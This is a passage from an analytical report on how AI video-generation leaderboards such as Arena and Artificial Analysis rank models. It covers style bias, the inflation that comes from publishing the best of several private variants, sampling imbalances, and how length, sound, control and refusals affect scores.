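Higher agreement is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, since telling every rater to prefer the brighter clip would also raise agreement. Liu and colleagues' guidelines count sharpness and rich detail as visual quality, so a clip with soft focus could lose even if the user wanted soft focus. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) corrects a rater's choice between two clips when the rater's separate scores clearly contradict it. This makes sense for its puzzles, where a character has to fetch a key before reaching a door,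 but on a matter of taste it would replace the rater's preference with the scoring rules.

Artificial Analysis's hints are milder, because they change with the prompt and voters still make their own choice. The company could measure how much the hints influence votes by hiding them from a random half of its evaluators and comparing the two groups' rankings.

### Adjusting scores for style

Arena has a statistical remedy for chatbots. LMSYS (2024) introduced it on 28 August 2024, after users wondered why some small models ranked so high. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a term for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

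log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γz.

Here β is the natural logarithm of a model's strength, z measures how much the two answers differ in style, and γ measures how much voters care about that difference. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

On this measure, a 20-word difference is small between answers of 500 and 520 words but large between answers of 20 and 40. The software estimates γ together with all the strengths, so a model no longer gets credit for votes it would be expected to win because its answers are long. Li and colleagues also included headings, bold type and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

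The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. As Li and colleagues point out, an answer that explains its reasoning may be both longer and better, and the votes alone can't show whether people were rewarding its length or its quality.

For video, z could be the difference in saturation, sharpness or amount of movement. This would be harder to interpret, since a user who asks for a neon-lit street wants saturated colours. Also, if each model's clips always had the same saturation, the software couldn't separate a preference for saturation from a preference for the model. It needs some prompts where the usually more vivid model makes the duller clip.

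It is unclear whether any video leaderboard makes such an adjustment. An image-to-video page on Arena from February 2026 included the label "Remove Style Control", which suggests an adjustment was switched on. But the label doesn't identify any visual feature, and Arena may have carried it over from its text rankings. Artificial Analysis evens out loudness before anyone votes, which is more reliable because it removes the difference itself. An experiment could test the effect of colour by having voters compare a clip with a more saturated copy of itself, since any preference would have to come from the saturation.

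### When should good looks count?

A preference ranking is supposed to measure what people like, so it is right for attractive clips to rank higher when the ranking is used to choose a model for advertisements or social media posts. Those clips have to please strangers who will watch them once, and a model that makes dull pictures is worse at the job. The weight voters give to the first seconds may also be realistic for these uses, because people scrolling through a feed decide quickly too.

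A clip's position in a side-by-side comparison, its loudness and a recognised brand can sway voters without making the clip better. Position doesn't matter when someone watches the clip alone, viewers can change the volume, and a company's reputation doesn't improve the picture.

It is also weaker when someone will work on the clip afterwards. A film editor who plans to match the colours to other shots gains little from a dramatic colour scheme and may have trouble removing it. Wu and colleagues' complaint that evaluations reward appearance over structure matters most when a clip has to be correct. An architect's client may love the evening light in a walkthrough but will still object if the staircase moves between shots.

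## Can a developer rise without a better model?

A developer can gain points on a leaderboard just by choosing which version of its model to publish. If it privately tests eight equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score, that score will be about 12 points too high on average. The developer can also tune a model to what voters reward, which may or may not help its customers. Most of the evidence on both practices comes from Arena's chatbot rankings, and far less is known about video.

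### Picking the luckiest of eight

Arena lets developers test unreleased models on its visitors. Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its policy in force in October 2026, Arena gives each model a code name, normally collects at least 1,000 votes, tells the developer the result privately and then takes the model down. Developers may test several versions and withdraw any of them early. When the video site opened, Arena told visitors they might see unreleased models there too.

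Suppose the eight versions each get a 95% interval of ±16 points. Such an interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so one standard deviation is 16/1.96, or about 8.2 points. By chance, some versions will score above their true strength and others below it. The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score is too high by about

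1.42 × 8.2 ≈ 12 points.

That is worth fewer than two extra votes in 100, but it is more than the two-point lead that put MiniMax H3 first for image-to-video with sound in October. The error grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks when each score is more precise:

| Versions tested | Expected error with intervals of ±16 | Expected error with intervals of ±9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 3 points |
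| 4 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 8 | 12 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 15 points | 9 points |
| 50 | 18 points | 10 points |

This calculation assumes that the versions are equally good, that their errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the published score is based on the same votes used to choose the version. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because all eight versions meet the same opponents. An error in an opponent's score moves all eight together, so it doesn't make any one of them stand out. If shared errors made up 30% of the variance, the 12 points would fall to about 10.

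If the versions differ in strength, private testing also finds a better model. If their true strengths had a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest-scoring version would score about 31 points above the average, and 26 of those points would reflect its greater strength.

Votes cast after release remove the part of the score that came from luck, because they played no role in the choice. If Arena pools old and new votes, the 12-point error falls to 6 once there are as many new votes as old ones, and to 3 once there are three times as many. If it discards the old votes, the error disappears immediately, but the score is less precise until enough new votes arrive. Arena labels the score of a model it tested anonymously "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive. Its policy doesn't specify how many are enough or whether the earlier votes still count.

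### An audit of the chatbot rankings

The main study of these practices is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own chatbots on Arena. They examined 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a search for code-named models in about 5,800 battles collected from Arena in early 2025. The search found 27 from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Meta had 43 when Arena's separate ranking for questions about images was included.

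Arena also showed some developers' models much more often than others'. The most-shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, appeared in more than 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of all the data, and 83 open-weight models together received less than 30%.

Their third complaint was that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts, which can be unfair if visitors later start asking for things it does well. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

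Singh and colleagues tested selective entry directly by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is well within the margins of error. The 38-point gap between the different versions is harder to explain by chance alone, so voters may have preferred the higher-scoring version.

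### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, welcomed some of the recommendations but disputed most of the findings. It objected first to a claim that open-source models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The lower figure leaves out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose licences restrict their use. With those models included, the study's own figures give a share of 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

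The larger dispute was over how much private testing inflates a score. The study's summary reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but its text reports about 50 points for 20. They can't both be right, since more variants should produce a larger gain. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. The rule used above for eight versions gives about 14 points in that case, so Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone.

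*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objection, argues that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. This mixing explains most of the gap between 11 points and 50 or 100. The note adds that a benchmark should also help developers find their best model, which is fair if every developer can do it. A company with 27 candidates will usually find a stronger one than a company with only one, even if its typical model is no better, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage.

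Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores weren't meaningfully different. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection that selective entry lets a developer publish the higher of two scores that differ only by chance.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as labs such as xAI and OpenAI. It added that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and had only ever ranked public ones. Arena also promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that its policy had been unclear on this. The reply didn't mention Meta's 27 models.

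As for sampling, Arena confirmed that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

### What has changed since 2025?

Arena has made several of the changes it promised. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allows every developer to test several variants, and promises a public list of retired models from 15 June 2025. In September, Arena added the "preliminary" label, which covers any model tested anonymously and later released. It had originally planned to use the label only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes.

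Arena also has stricter rules for a developer that wants a model ranked just before its release. The developer must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. A developer can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

Developers can still keep poor results from code-named tests private. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every result and limit developers to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. If it published the number of variants tested alongside each preliminary score, readers could estimate the error from a table like the one above.

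### Which findings apply to video?

The audit ended in April 2025, about four months before Arena published its first video rankings. No equivalent study of video seems to exist, but Arena's public vote totals allow a partial check.

| Finding on the chatbot rankings | Evidence on video |
|---|---|
| Some developers test many private variants | Arena allows it; the number is unknown |
| Publishing the best variant inflates its score | Nobody has tested this directly |
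| Arena shows some models far more than others | The public vote totals confirm it |
| Arena retires open-weight models more often | Not clearly, when models of similar rank are compared |
| Training on Arena data helps on Arena-style prompts | Nobody has tested this |

A developer can also get several chances at first place by entering several public versions of a model. On 6 March 2026, Google had four versions of Veo 3.1 in Arena's top five for text-to-video, and the highest scored 7 points above the average of the four. Given their margins of error, chance alone would put the best of four equally good versions about 7 points above their average. By 12 May, Google's best score had fallen by 9 points, while OpenAI's had risen by 1.

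These changes are within the margins of error, and the four versions may not have been equally good, but the changes fit the idea that part of Google's March lead was luck. Nothing was hidden in this case, because Arena published all four scores.

Checking for removals requires matching the March and May tables by developer and score. Of the 12 lowest-ranked models in March, 11 had gained fewer than 200 votes by May or had lost some, presumably to filters. These were all six proprietary models and five of the six open-weight ones. The other open-weight model, from Lightricks, gained more than 21,000 votes. Arena therefore seems to have stopped showing weak video models regardless of their licence. However, the whole ranking had only six open-weight models, all in the bottom 12.

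### What uneven sampling distorts

By 12 May, the xAI model with 17 times as many votes as HappyHorse had appeared in about a quarter of Arena's text-to-video comparisons, while the average model had appeared in about 5%. HappyHorse had fewer votes partly because it had joined much more recently. Between 6 March and 12 May, the xAI model's total grew by 74,319 and the overall total by 174,110, so the model was in roughly 43% of the new comparisons. That share is higher than the 34% maximum in the chatbot audit, although the audit's figure was for a single day.

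Quality doesn't explain why the model appeared so often, since it ranked sixth in March and eighth in May. Under its April policy, Arena could show new and leading models more often. The October version no longer mentions this, but still permits adjustments for "overall user experience". Arena hasn't published an explanation, but speed may be part of it. Visitors can wait up to 10 minutes for their clips, so a fast, reliable model should lose fewer votes to people who give up.

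The extra votes don't raise xAI's score. A model that wins 60% of its votes gets the same score from 1,000 votes as from 100,000 if the opponents are equally strong in both cases. Because Arena gives less weight to frequent pairings, the xAI model also affects its opponents' scores less than its vote total suggests. Arena claims that this weighting keeps the scores unbiased however it samples the models.

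That claim holds only if the votes differ in nothing but which models were compared. If visitors started asking for more dialogue in April, a model with mostly older votes would be scored on different requests than a newer model, and weighting the pairings wouldn't correct for that.

Uneven sampling also gives some companies more data than others. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt sent to that model. If xAI and Alibaba both ran their own models, xAI would have received at least 17 times as many text-to-video prompts as Alibaba did for HappyHorse. These prompts show what Arena's visitors ask for, so they are useful for training a model and for tuning one to Arena.

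### Tuning a model to the test

Some generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before making the video. "A woman in a purple snow jacket is skiing" might become a paragraph about low sun, flying powder and a camera following the skier downhill. The clip may look far better even though the video model is the same. Artificial Analysis turns this feature on only if the developer recommends it. Arena's still-image ranking included a version of Alibaba's Qwen model with "Prompt-Extend" in its name, so readers could tell what they were comparing.

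Prompt rewriting helps customers who get the same feature and want the details it adds. It is less useful to a director who has already specified the light and camera, because it may produce a different shot from the one requested. Readers can't tell from a leaderboard score whether rewriting would help them.

A developer could also enter a version made specially for the leaderboard. In April 2025, Meta entered a chatbot called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version and changed its policies.

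A video developer could also rise by giving a leaderboard a slower, more expensive setting than customers normally get. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by testing services that are, or will be, publicly available. It labels a service "Modified" if changes to the original model affect its output, and it can limit how many variants of one model it lists. Web Directions' *Artificial Analysis*, a summary of an interview with the founders, mentions a "mystery shopper" policy against manipulation. Presumably, Artificial Analysis sometimes buys access as an ordinary customer would, so a developer can't give it special treatment.

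A developer can also tune a generator more subtly by training on votes. It trains one model to predict which of two clips people will prefer, then adjusts the generator to make clips that the predictor scores highly. The generator should learn to move people more naturally if voters prefer that, but it will also learn to use strong colours if voters prefer them, whether or not customers do.

Singh and colleagues tested how much a chatbot can gain from Arena data. They trained three copies of a small language model with the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena battles. An AI judge then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts.

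| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's wins more than doubled, which the study reports as a 112% gain. Arena correctly objected that the test used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so it didn't show a 112% gain on the live leaderboard. The experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of prompt without gaining general knowledge.

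Some of that improvement may be useful to people who ask similar questions. Likewise, training a video model on Arena prompts should help most with the sort of clips Arena's visitors like to make. A company that makes instructional videos for factory workers might see little benefit. Comparing a model's rank on Arena with its rank on Artificial Analysis's private prompts would give a rough idea of whether the gains extend to other prompts, although the two sites also have different voters.

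### How few votes can change first place?

A developer could also rise through fraudulent voting. Someone who wants its model to win, and can recognise the model's clips, might vote for them whatever their quality. Arena's hidden names, compulsory accounts, daily limit and vote filters make this harder, as does Artificial Analysis's use of screened evaluators. There are no reports of fraud in the video rankings in Arena's changelog, but successful fraud would be hard for outsiders to detect.

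Close rankings can be fragile even when every vote is honest. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes in a chatbot ranking, or 3 in every 100,000, could change which model came first if the most influential votes were chosen. Zhang's *LMArena*, a profile of the company for the investment firm Contrary, says a few hundred votes can meaningfully alter a ranking.

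The two figures are compatible because the number of votes needed to change the order depends on the size of the lead. A handful is enough when two models are almost level, as Google's and OpenAI's were on Arena's video ranking in January 2026. Erasing Seedance's 22-point lead over HappyHorse in May would have meant removing roughly 175 to 375 of HappyHorse's losses, depending on how strong its opponents were. Nobody seems to have run the search by Huang and colleagues on video votes, but it would probably reveal the same uncertainty about first place that the rank ranges already show.

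### Who pays the operators?

Arena earns money from the companies it ranks. Its paid service, AI Evaluations, started in September 2025 and gives developers and other businesses detailed analyses based on visitors' votes. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers can also get samples of the underlying data to check the results. Roof and Drew report in The Information that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft are customers.

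Arena's annualised revenue rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, although The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur. In October, investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion. In its funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI. Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*, calls the platform "free and independent".

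Zhang sees a conflict of interest because Arena's need for revenue could push it to favour large customers. Arena also has a strong reason not to, because developers pay partly for the credibility of its votes, which a proven case of favouritism would damage. But the paid service could still help customers without any change to the rules. According to LMArena's January press release, OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to improve their models for user preferences. A developer with detailed feedback from Arena's voters is better placed to please them than one that sees only its public score.

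Artificial Analysis has a similar conflict of interest. It sells subscriptions to AI labs and other businesses from $3,000 a quarter, and runs private benchmarks for AI companies. It also advertises "AI Launch Support", which offers developers performance figures, brand materials and "independent validation" for a new release. It promises to take no money for a listing or a favourable result, which rules out the most obvious abuse. But it still chooses and retires prompts and decides which variants to list, while some of the affected developers are its customers.

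No public evidence shows that either company has changed a video ranking for a customer. xAI, an Arena customer, had by far the most-shown text-to-video model in May. But that model ranked only eighth, and its speed could explain how often it appeared. Arena could make such suspicions easier to check by publishing how often it offers each video model to visitors, including in battles that end without a vote.

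## How can clips of different length, sound and control be compared?

Kling 4.0 can make a 30-second clip in 4K, but the standard settings on Artificial Analysis call for 10 seconds at no more than 1080p. Equal settings are fair because no model can win just by offering a longer or sharper clip, but they also hide features that some customers pay for. If every model could compete at its best settings, voters might compare a 30-second 4K clip from Kling with an eight-second clip from Google's Veo 3.1. If they preferred Kling, it would be unclear whether they liked its movement, its sharpness or its longer story.

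To separate the effects of length, resolution and sound, an operator would have to test each model at two settings of each, in every combination. That takes 2³ = 8 sets of clips per model and many more votes.

Arena allows more of these differences between clips. Its clips typically last 5 to 8 seconds, and only some have sound. Arena lists some settings as separate variants, such as the 480p and 720p versions of xAI's Grok Imagine Video, so readers can compare those two directly. But when a silent clip is paired with one that has sound, each voter decides how much the sound should count.

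### Ten seconds, widescreen, up to 1080p

For text-to-video and image-to-video, Artificial Analysis generates 10-second widescreen (16:9) clips at 1080p and 24 frames per second, or the nearest values a model supports. If a model accepts a seed, the number that fixes its random noise, the company always uses 42, so it can't try several seeds and keep the best clip. It leaves technical settings, such as the number of refinement steps, at the developer's defaults, and evens out the clips' loudness before anyone votes.

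A model that can't reach 10 seconds competes at its maximum length. An 8-second clip has less time to finish an action, but also less time to show a fault. If each second of video had a 5% chance of containing a visible fault, an 8-second clip would be free of faults 66% of the time and a 10-second clip 60% of the time. The 8-second minimum viewing time also covers all of the shorter clip but not all of the longer one.

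For a 30-second clip, the same fault rate leaves only 21% of clips clean, while a 3% fault rate would leave 40%. At 10 seconds the two models would be closer in relative terms, at 60% and 74%. Wan 3.0 and Kling 4.0 can both make 30-second clips, so the standard 10-second test covers a third of their range. It doesn't show whether a face stays the same until the end, or count the benefit of not having to join three clips. Comparing their 30-second clips with 10-second ones would also be unfair, because the longer clips have three times as long to fail.

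Resolution seems to matter less than one might expect. A 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p frame, and Artificial Analysis doesn't enlarge the smaller one. Even so, Artificial Analysis's two highest-ranked models for image-to-video with sound in October were a 768p version of MiniMax H3 and a 720p version of FLUX 3 Max. Its June text-to-video ranking included two Kling models at both resolutions:

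| Model | 1080p (Pro) | 720p (Standard) | Expected votes for 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 1,093 | 1,087 | 51 in 100 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 1,099 | 1,081 | 53 in 100 |

Only the 18-point gap for Omni is too large for chance to easily explain. Pro and Standard may differ in more than resolution, so sharpness may not account for all of those three extra votes in 100. Sharpness could matter more on a cinema screen, where a customer might need 1080p or 4K.

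A model's high rank at one resolution may not apply to every way of using it. MiniMax's own service offers H3 at 2K, which is sharper than what voters saw in October. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that the downloadable version can't produce 2K video because MiniMax left out the 2K module. MiniMax also left out the software that converts prompts and reference inputs into a structured form for the model.

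Another limit is that all the generated clips on Artificial Analysis are widescreen, even though one of its ten use cases is social media, where many people watch vertical video on a phone. Seedance 2.0 can produce six aspect ratios, including vertical 9:16, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Composing badly in that format would not lower a model's rank.

### What sound did for Seedance 2.0

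In June 2026, HappyHorse-1.0 led Seedance 2.0 by 84 points for silent text-to-video on Artificial Analysis, but the two tied for clips with sound. HappyHorse should therefore win about 62 of every 100 silent matchups against Seedance and half of those with sound.

It would be easy to conclude that HappyHorse had poor sound. The scores of other models point to a different explanation. Artificial Analysis gave scores in both rankings for three competitors, which makes it possible to see which of the two models moved:

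| Lead over | HappyHorse, silent | HappyHorse, with sound | Seedance, silent | Seedance, with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 107 | 118 | 23 | 118 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 124 | 133 | 40 | 133 |
| Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) | 125 | 112 | 41 | 112 |

HappyHorse's average lead over the three competitors hardly changed, at 119 points without sound and 121 with it. Seedance's lead rose from 35 points to 121 when sound was included.

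The most obvious reason is that Seedance makes better sound than the others. But the two rankings may also have used different prompts. Artificial Analysis now writes dialogue into many of the prompts for clips with sound. If it already did so in June, Seedance may have gained because it animates talking people well, which would help it on those prompts even with the volume off. A model may also produce different visuals when it generates sound at the same time, which could help one model and hurt another.

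Careless voting can't explain the tie. Random votes shrink every gap, but the gaps between these two models and the rest stayed large.

Artificial Analysis could test these explanations by muting the clips from the sound ranking for some evaluators. If HappyHorse led Seedance again, the soundtrack must have removed its lead. If the two were still level, the cause would be the prompts or the pictures.

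The ranking also depends on the task. In October's image-to-video ranking with sound, Seedance 2.0 had 1,121 points and HappyHorse-1.0 had 1,042, which corresponds to Seedance winning about 61 of every 100 votes between the two. A studio that adds its own music and narration to clips made from text had good reason to choose HappyHorse in June, but one animating photographs of people talking would have done better with Seedance.

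### Getting the clip the user had in mind

Sound and resolution are easy to switch on or off. Control is harder to compare because it covers several different features. A user may want to choose the camera movement, fix the first and last frames, supply a face or a voice, plan several shots, or change one detail of a finished clip.

The leaderboards test some kinds of control. Some of Artificial Analysis's prompts specify close-ups, crane shots, whip pans and other camera work, and others ask for several shots with the same characters. For image-to-video, it shows evaluators the starting image beside the prompt so they can judge how faithfully each clip follows the image. It doesn't supply a last frame, so Kling 4.0 gets no credit for letting users specify as many as ten frames along the way.

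Even on these prompts, evaluators choose the clip they prefer. If the prompt calls for the camera to move slowly towards a woman's face and one model produces a beautiful shot from a fixed camera, some evaluators will still choose that shot. A director who needs the camera movement couldn't use it.

A vote on one clip also leaves out what happens next. Users look at the result, change the prompt or a reference input and try again. Suppose model A gives the user what they wanted in 60% of runs, and each new run is a fresh attempt. The chance of success within n runs is

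1 − 0.4ⁿ,

or 84% after two runs and 94% after three. Model B gets it right in only 50% of first runs, but it lets the user correct the fault, and the correction works 90% of the time. After one run and one correction, B's success rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95%. Voters who saw only the first clips would probably rank A higher, though a user with time for only two attempts would be more likely to succeed with B.

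Figures on first-run success are scarce. 光锥智能's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* (2026) cites a Chinese brokerage's estimate that up to about 90% of Seedance 2.0's first runs succeed, compared with an earlier industry average of about 20%. At those rates, a user would need an average of 1.1 runs instead of five. But 90% is the upper end of the estimate, and the success rate depends on who is judging, since a social media user might accept a clip that a film editor would reject.

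ByteDance has also added a way to edit a chosen moment within a Seedance clip. This might save many reruns, but if it doesn't change how the first clip looks, it wouldn't raise the model's score for generating video.

### Do editing rankings measure control?

Votes on edited videos come closer to testing control, because the source clip limits what a good result can look like. For instance, changing a skier's jacket from purple to orange shouldn't alter the snow or the camera movement.

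Artificial Analysis divides its editing prompts into five groups: changes to objects or backgrounds, visual effects, movement of subjects or the camera, sound and speech, and edits that combine several changes. Each instruction must refer to something in the clip. To specify timing, it must name a visible event, such as a door opening, rather than a time in seconds.

Models that score about the same at generating clips can differ at editing them. On 6 August, Atlas Cloud, which sells access to video models, published two models' scores on Artificial Analysis. Gemini Omni Flash led MiniMax H3 by 5 points in text-to-video and 2 in image-to-video, while H3 led by 9 in editing. All three leads are tiny. Later that month, Atlas Cloud listed Wan 3.0 first in editing with 1,189 points, 57 more than H3 had on 6 August. If H3's score hadn't moved, Wan would win about 58 of every 100 votes against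 it. In October, Wan was 13 points behind H3 in image-to-video with sound.

Another leaderboard, apparently Arena's, shows a similar split. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update with Video API* reports that Gemini Omni Flash ranked first in generation but second in editing, where it scored 1,347 points to Seedance 2.0's 1,377. Google's own raters judged 504 edits and put Gemini Omni Flash first for both overall preference and following instructions. The public ranking is better evidence here, because Google chose the examples and competitors in its own test.

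A single vote still combines judgments of several qualities, which *VEFX-Bench* scores separately. Its automatic scorer rates each edit from 1 to 4 for following the instruction, for rendering quality and for leaving the rest of the clip unchanged. All ten systems in its May 2026 ranking scored higher for rendering than for following instructions. Scores on different criteria may not be comparable, but the differences between systems are informative. Grok Imagine scored highest for leaving the rest of the clip unchanged, with 3.38, but only 2.61 for following instructions. Kling o3 Omni, which ranked first overall, scored 3.04 and 3.03 respectively. A system that changes too little will score well on preservation even if it fails to make the requested edit. *VEFX-Bench* therefore multiplies the three scores together and counts instruction-following twice, so that a high score on one criterion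 can't easily make up for a failure on another.

These tests give each model only one editing instruction, so their rankings can't show which models perform best over a series of edits. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash lets users make a series of changes through conversation, and each new change can undo an earlier one. Even if each step independently succeeded 90% of the time, all five steps in a series would succeed only 59% of the time.

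### A face from one file and a dunk from another

Reference inputs add another problem because the model has to use the right part of each file. A user might supply a photograph of a man, a video of someone else dunking a basketball and a recording of a third person's voice. The clip should show the man performing that dunk and speaking new lines in that voice, without showing the original player or repeating the words in the recording.

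*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark released in September, has 380 such tasks, each with 2 to 10 reference files. The files play nine roles: subject, prop, scene, style, motion, camera movement, visual effects, speech and music. An AI judge compares clips from two models at a time, in both orders, and records a tie if its choice changes with the order. On 38 tasks the researchers had set aside, the judge agreed with human experts about 86% of the time when both picked a winner.

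In one comparison, both clips showed the right man about equally well. One kept the camera still, as the instructions required, but showed an ordinary dunk. In the other, the camera moved, but the man performed the unusual dunk from the reference video, with one leg stretched forward and the ball held low. The judge chose the second because the dunk mattered more to the request. A different user might care more about the camera, so judges in this kind of test must also decide which instructions matter most.

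Seedance 2.5 came first out of five models. The table compares its results with the image-to-video ranking with sound on Artificial Analysis in October:

| Seedance 2.5 against | Expected wins on Artificial Analysis | Actual wins on ORAV |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 50% | 60% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 52% | 58% |
| Wan 3.0 | 52% | 75% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 68% | 80% |

Seedance 2.5 and Wan 3.0 were almost level at animating one picture but far apart at combining several files. Part of this could come from the AI judge, which would widen every gap if it voted more consistently than people. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap between Wan and Kling narrowed. Wan would be expected to win 67% of votes against Kling on Artificial Analysis, but it won 57% on ORAV.

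Wan often copied too much from its reference material. In 9 of the 78 speech tasks that the researchers could check, it replayed the reference recording, and some of its clips showed the people and setting from the motion video instead of the ones requested. Across all five models, 95% of the judge's explanations for calling a clip unusable mentioned this kind of copying. Copying also makes simple similarity scores misleading. Kling finished last even though its clips resembled the reference pictures of their subjects almost as closely as Seedance 2.5's did.

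The ranking depended on which files a task supplied. MiniMax H3 was third overall but first on tasks with a voice recording. When the files supplied only a subject and a voice, H3 was expected to win 78% of its comparisons, against 58% for Seedance 2.5. When they also supplied a movement, Seedance 2.5 was expected to win 73% and H3 54%. Each combination had only nine tasks, so the exact percentages aren't reliable, but H3 also did worse than both Seedance models across the much larger set of tasks with a motion video.

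Kling's last place shows that settings are still a problem in a test of control. The tested version had no input for audio references, so the researchers used a workaround that kept the original soundtrack. Kling's clips matched the reference voices almost perfectly but had the wrong words, and it lost nearly every speech task. On the tasks without audio references, it ranked fourth, ahead of Wan. The missing input counts against Kling for users who need a particular voice, but the ranking without audio references is the better guide for everyone else.

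### Several shots and longer videos

Neither Artificial Analysis nor Arena has a separate ranking for 30-second clips. Artificial Analysis tests stories with several shots, but within its usual 10 seconds, so three shots would average just over three seconds each. Viewers could notice in that time that an actor's coat has changed colour after a cut, but not whether a model can sustain a whole scene.

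Researchers have begun to build tests for longer videos. *ORAV* cites two from 2026: MSAVBench, for videos with several shots, and LongAV-Compass, for videos around a minute long. Longer videos take more time to judge. Watching both videos in each of 1,000 comparisons takes at least 33 hours if they are one minute long, but under 6 hours if they are 10 seconds long. The votes are also harder to interpret, because one video may have the better opening and the other the better ending.

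*VibeVideoBench* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) included videos up to 15 minutes long, but it tested AI agents that weren't allowed to use a video generator. It gave nine agents 239 tasks, such as lessons, explanations of research papers and animated charts. The agents had to write programs that drew every frame and produced the sound, and deliver a finished video within an hour.

Three panels of AI judges rated each video's quality and checked it against about 54 requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 97% of the checks, but met every core requirement on only 76% of the tasks. In one task based on Super Mario, a video in which Mario fails to grow after touching a mushroom would fail even if it passed the other 58 checks. More can go wrong in a longer video, and a single error may be enough to make a lesson or a product demonstration useless. Because a vote between two videos doesn't show whether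 either is good enough, Diao and colleagues let human voters choose "both bad".

### What should a missing clip cost?

Sometimes there is no clip to judge, because a service may refuse to animate a photograph of a real person or a program may crash. When a video-editing model declines some prompts, Artificial Analysis rates it only on the prompts it completed and adds a note saying so. Declined prompts include those involving clips of real people, copyrighted material and changes to speech.

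In an exam, a student who could skip the hard questions would get a higher average. A pairwise ranking is less easy to distort, because a hard prompt is hard for both models. Skipping prompts raises a model's score only if it would have done worse than usual against its opponents on those prompts. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons on most prompts but would win only 40% on the fifth of prompts that show real people. Its win rate then depends on how the leaderboard treats refusals:

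| Treatment of the prompts with real people | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The model completes them | 56% |
| The model declines, and they don't count | 60% |
| The model declines, and they count as losses | 48% |

The same model could be above or below average, depending on the rule.

SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, scores a blocked prompt as zero. 快科技 reported that in its image-to-video ranking of 23 October, MiniMax H3 scored 71.46, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash 67.38 and Seedance 2.5 64.63. Restrictions on real people, clip length and content stopped Gemini, Seedance and PixVerse V6 from completing some of the prompts. On Artificial Analysis that month, H3, Seedance 2.5 and Gemini were within 8 points of one another for image-to-video with sound, so each would win about half its votes against the others.

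快科技 doesn't give the number of blocked prompts, but a small share could have put Seedance and Gemini behind H3. If the total is an average over all prompts, Seedance's average on the prompts it completed would equal H3's score with 9.6% of its prompts blocked, and Gemini's would with 5.7% blocked. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so refusals may explain only part of the gap.

Zero is the right score for a customer who needs those prompts and can't run them through any other service. An advertising agency that works with photographs of real actors can't use a model that rejects them, however good its landscapes are. The same zeros would mislead a studio that makes cartoons. The restriction may also come from the service rather than the model. For example, ByteDance's CapCut app blocks images with real faces as input to Seedance 2.0.

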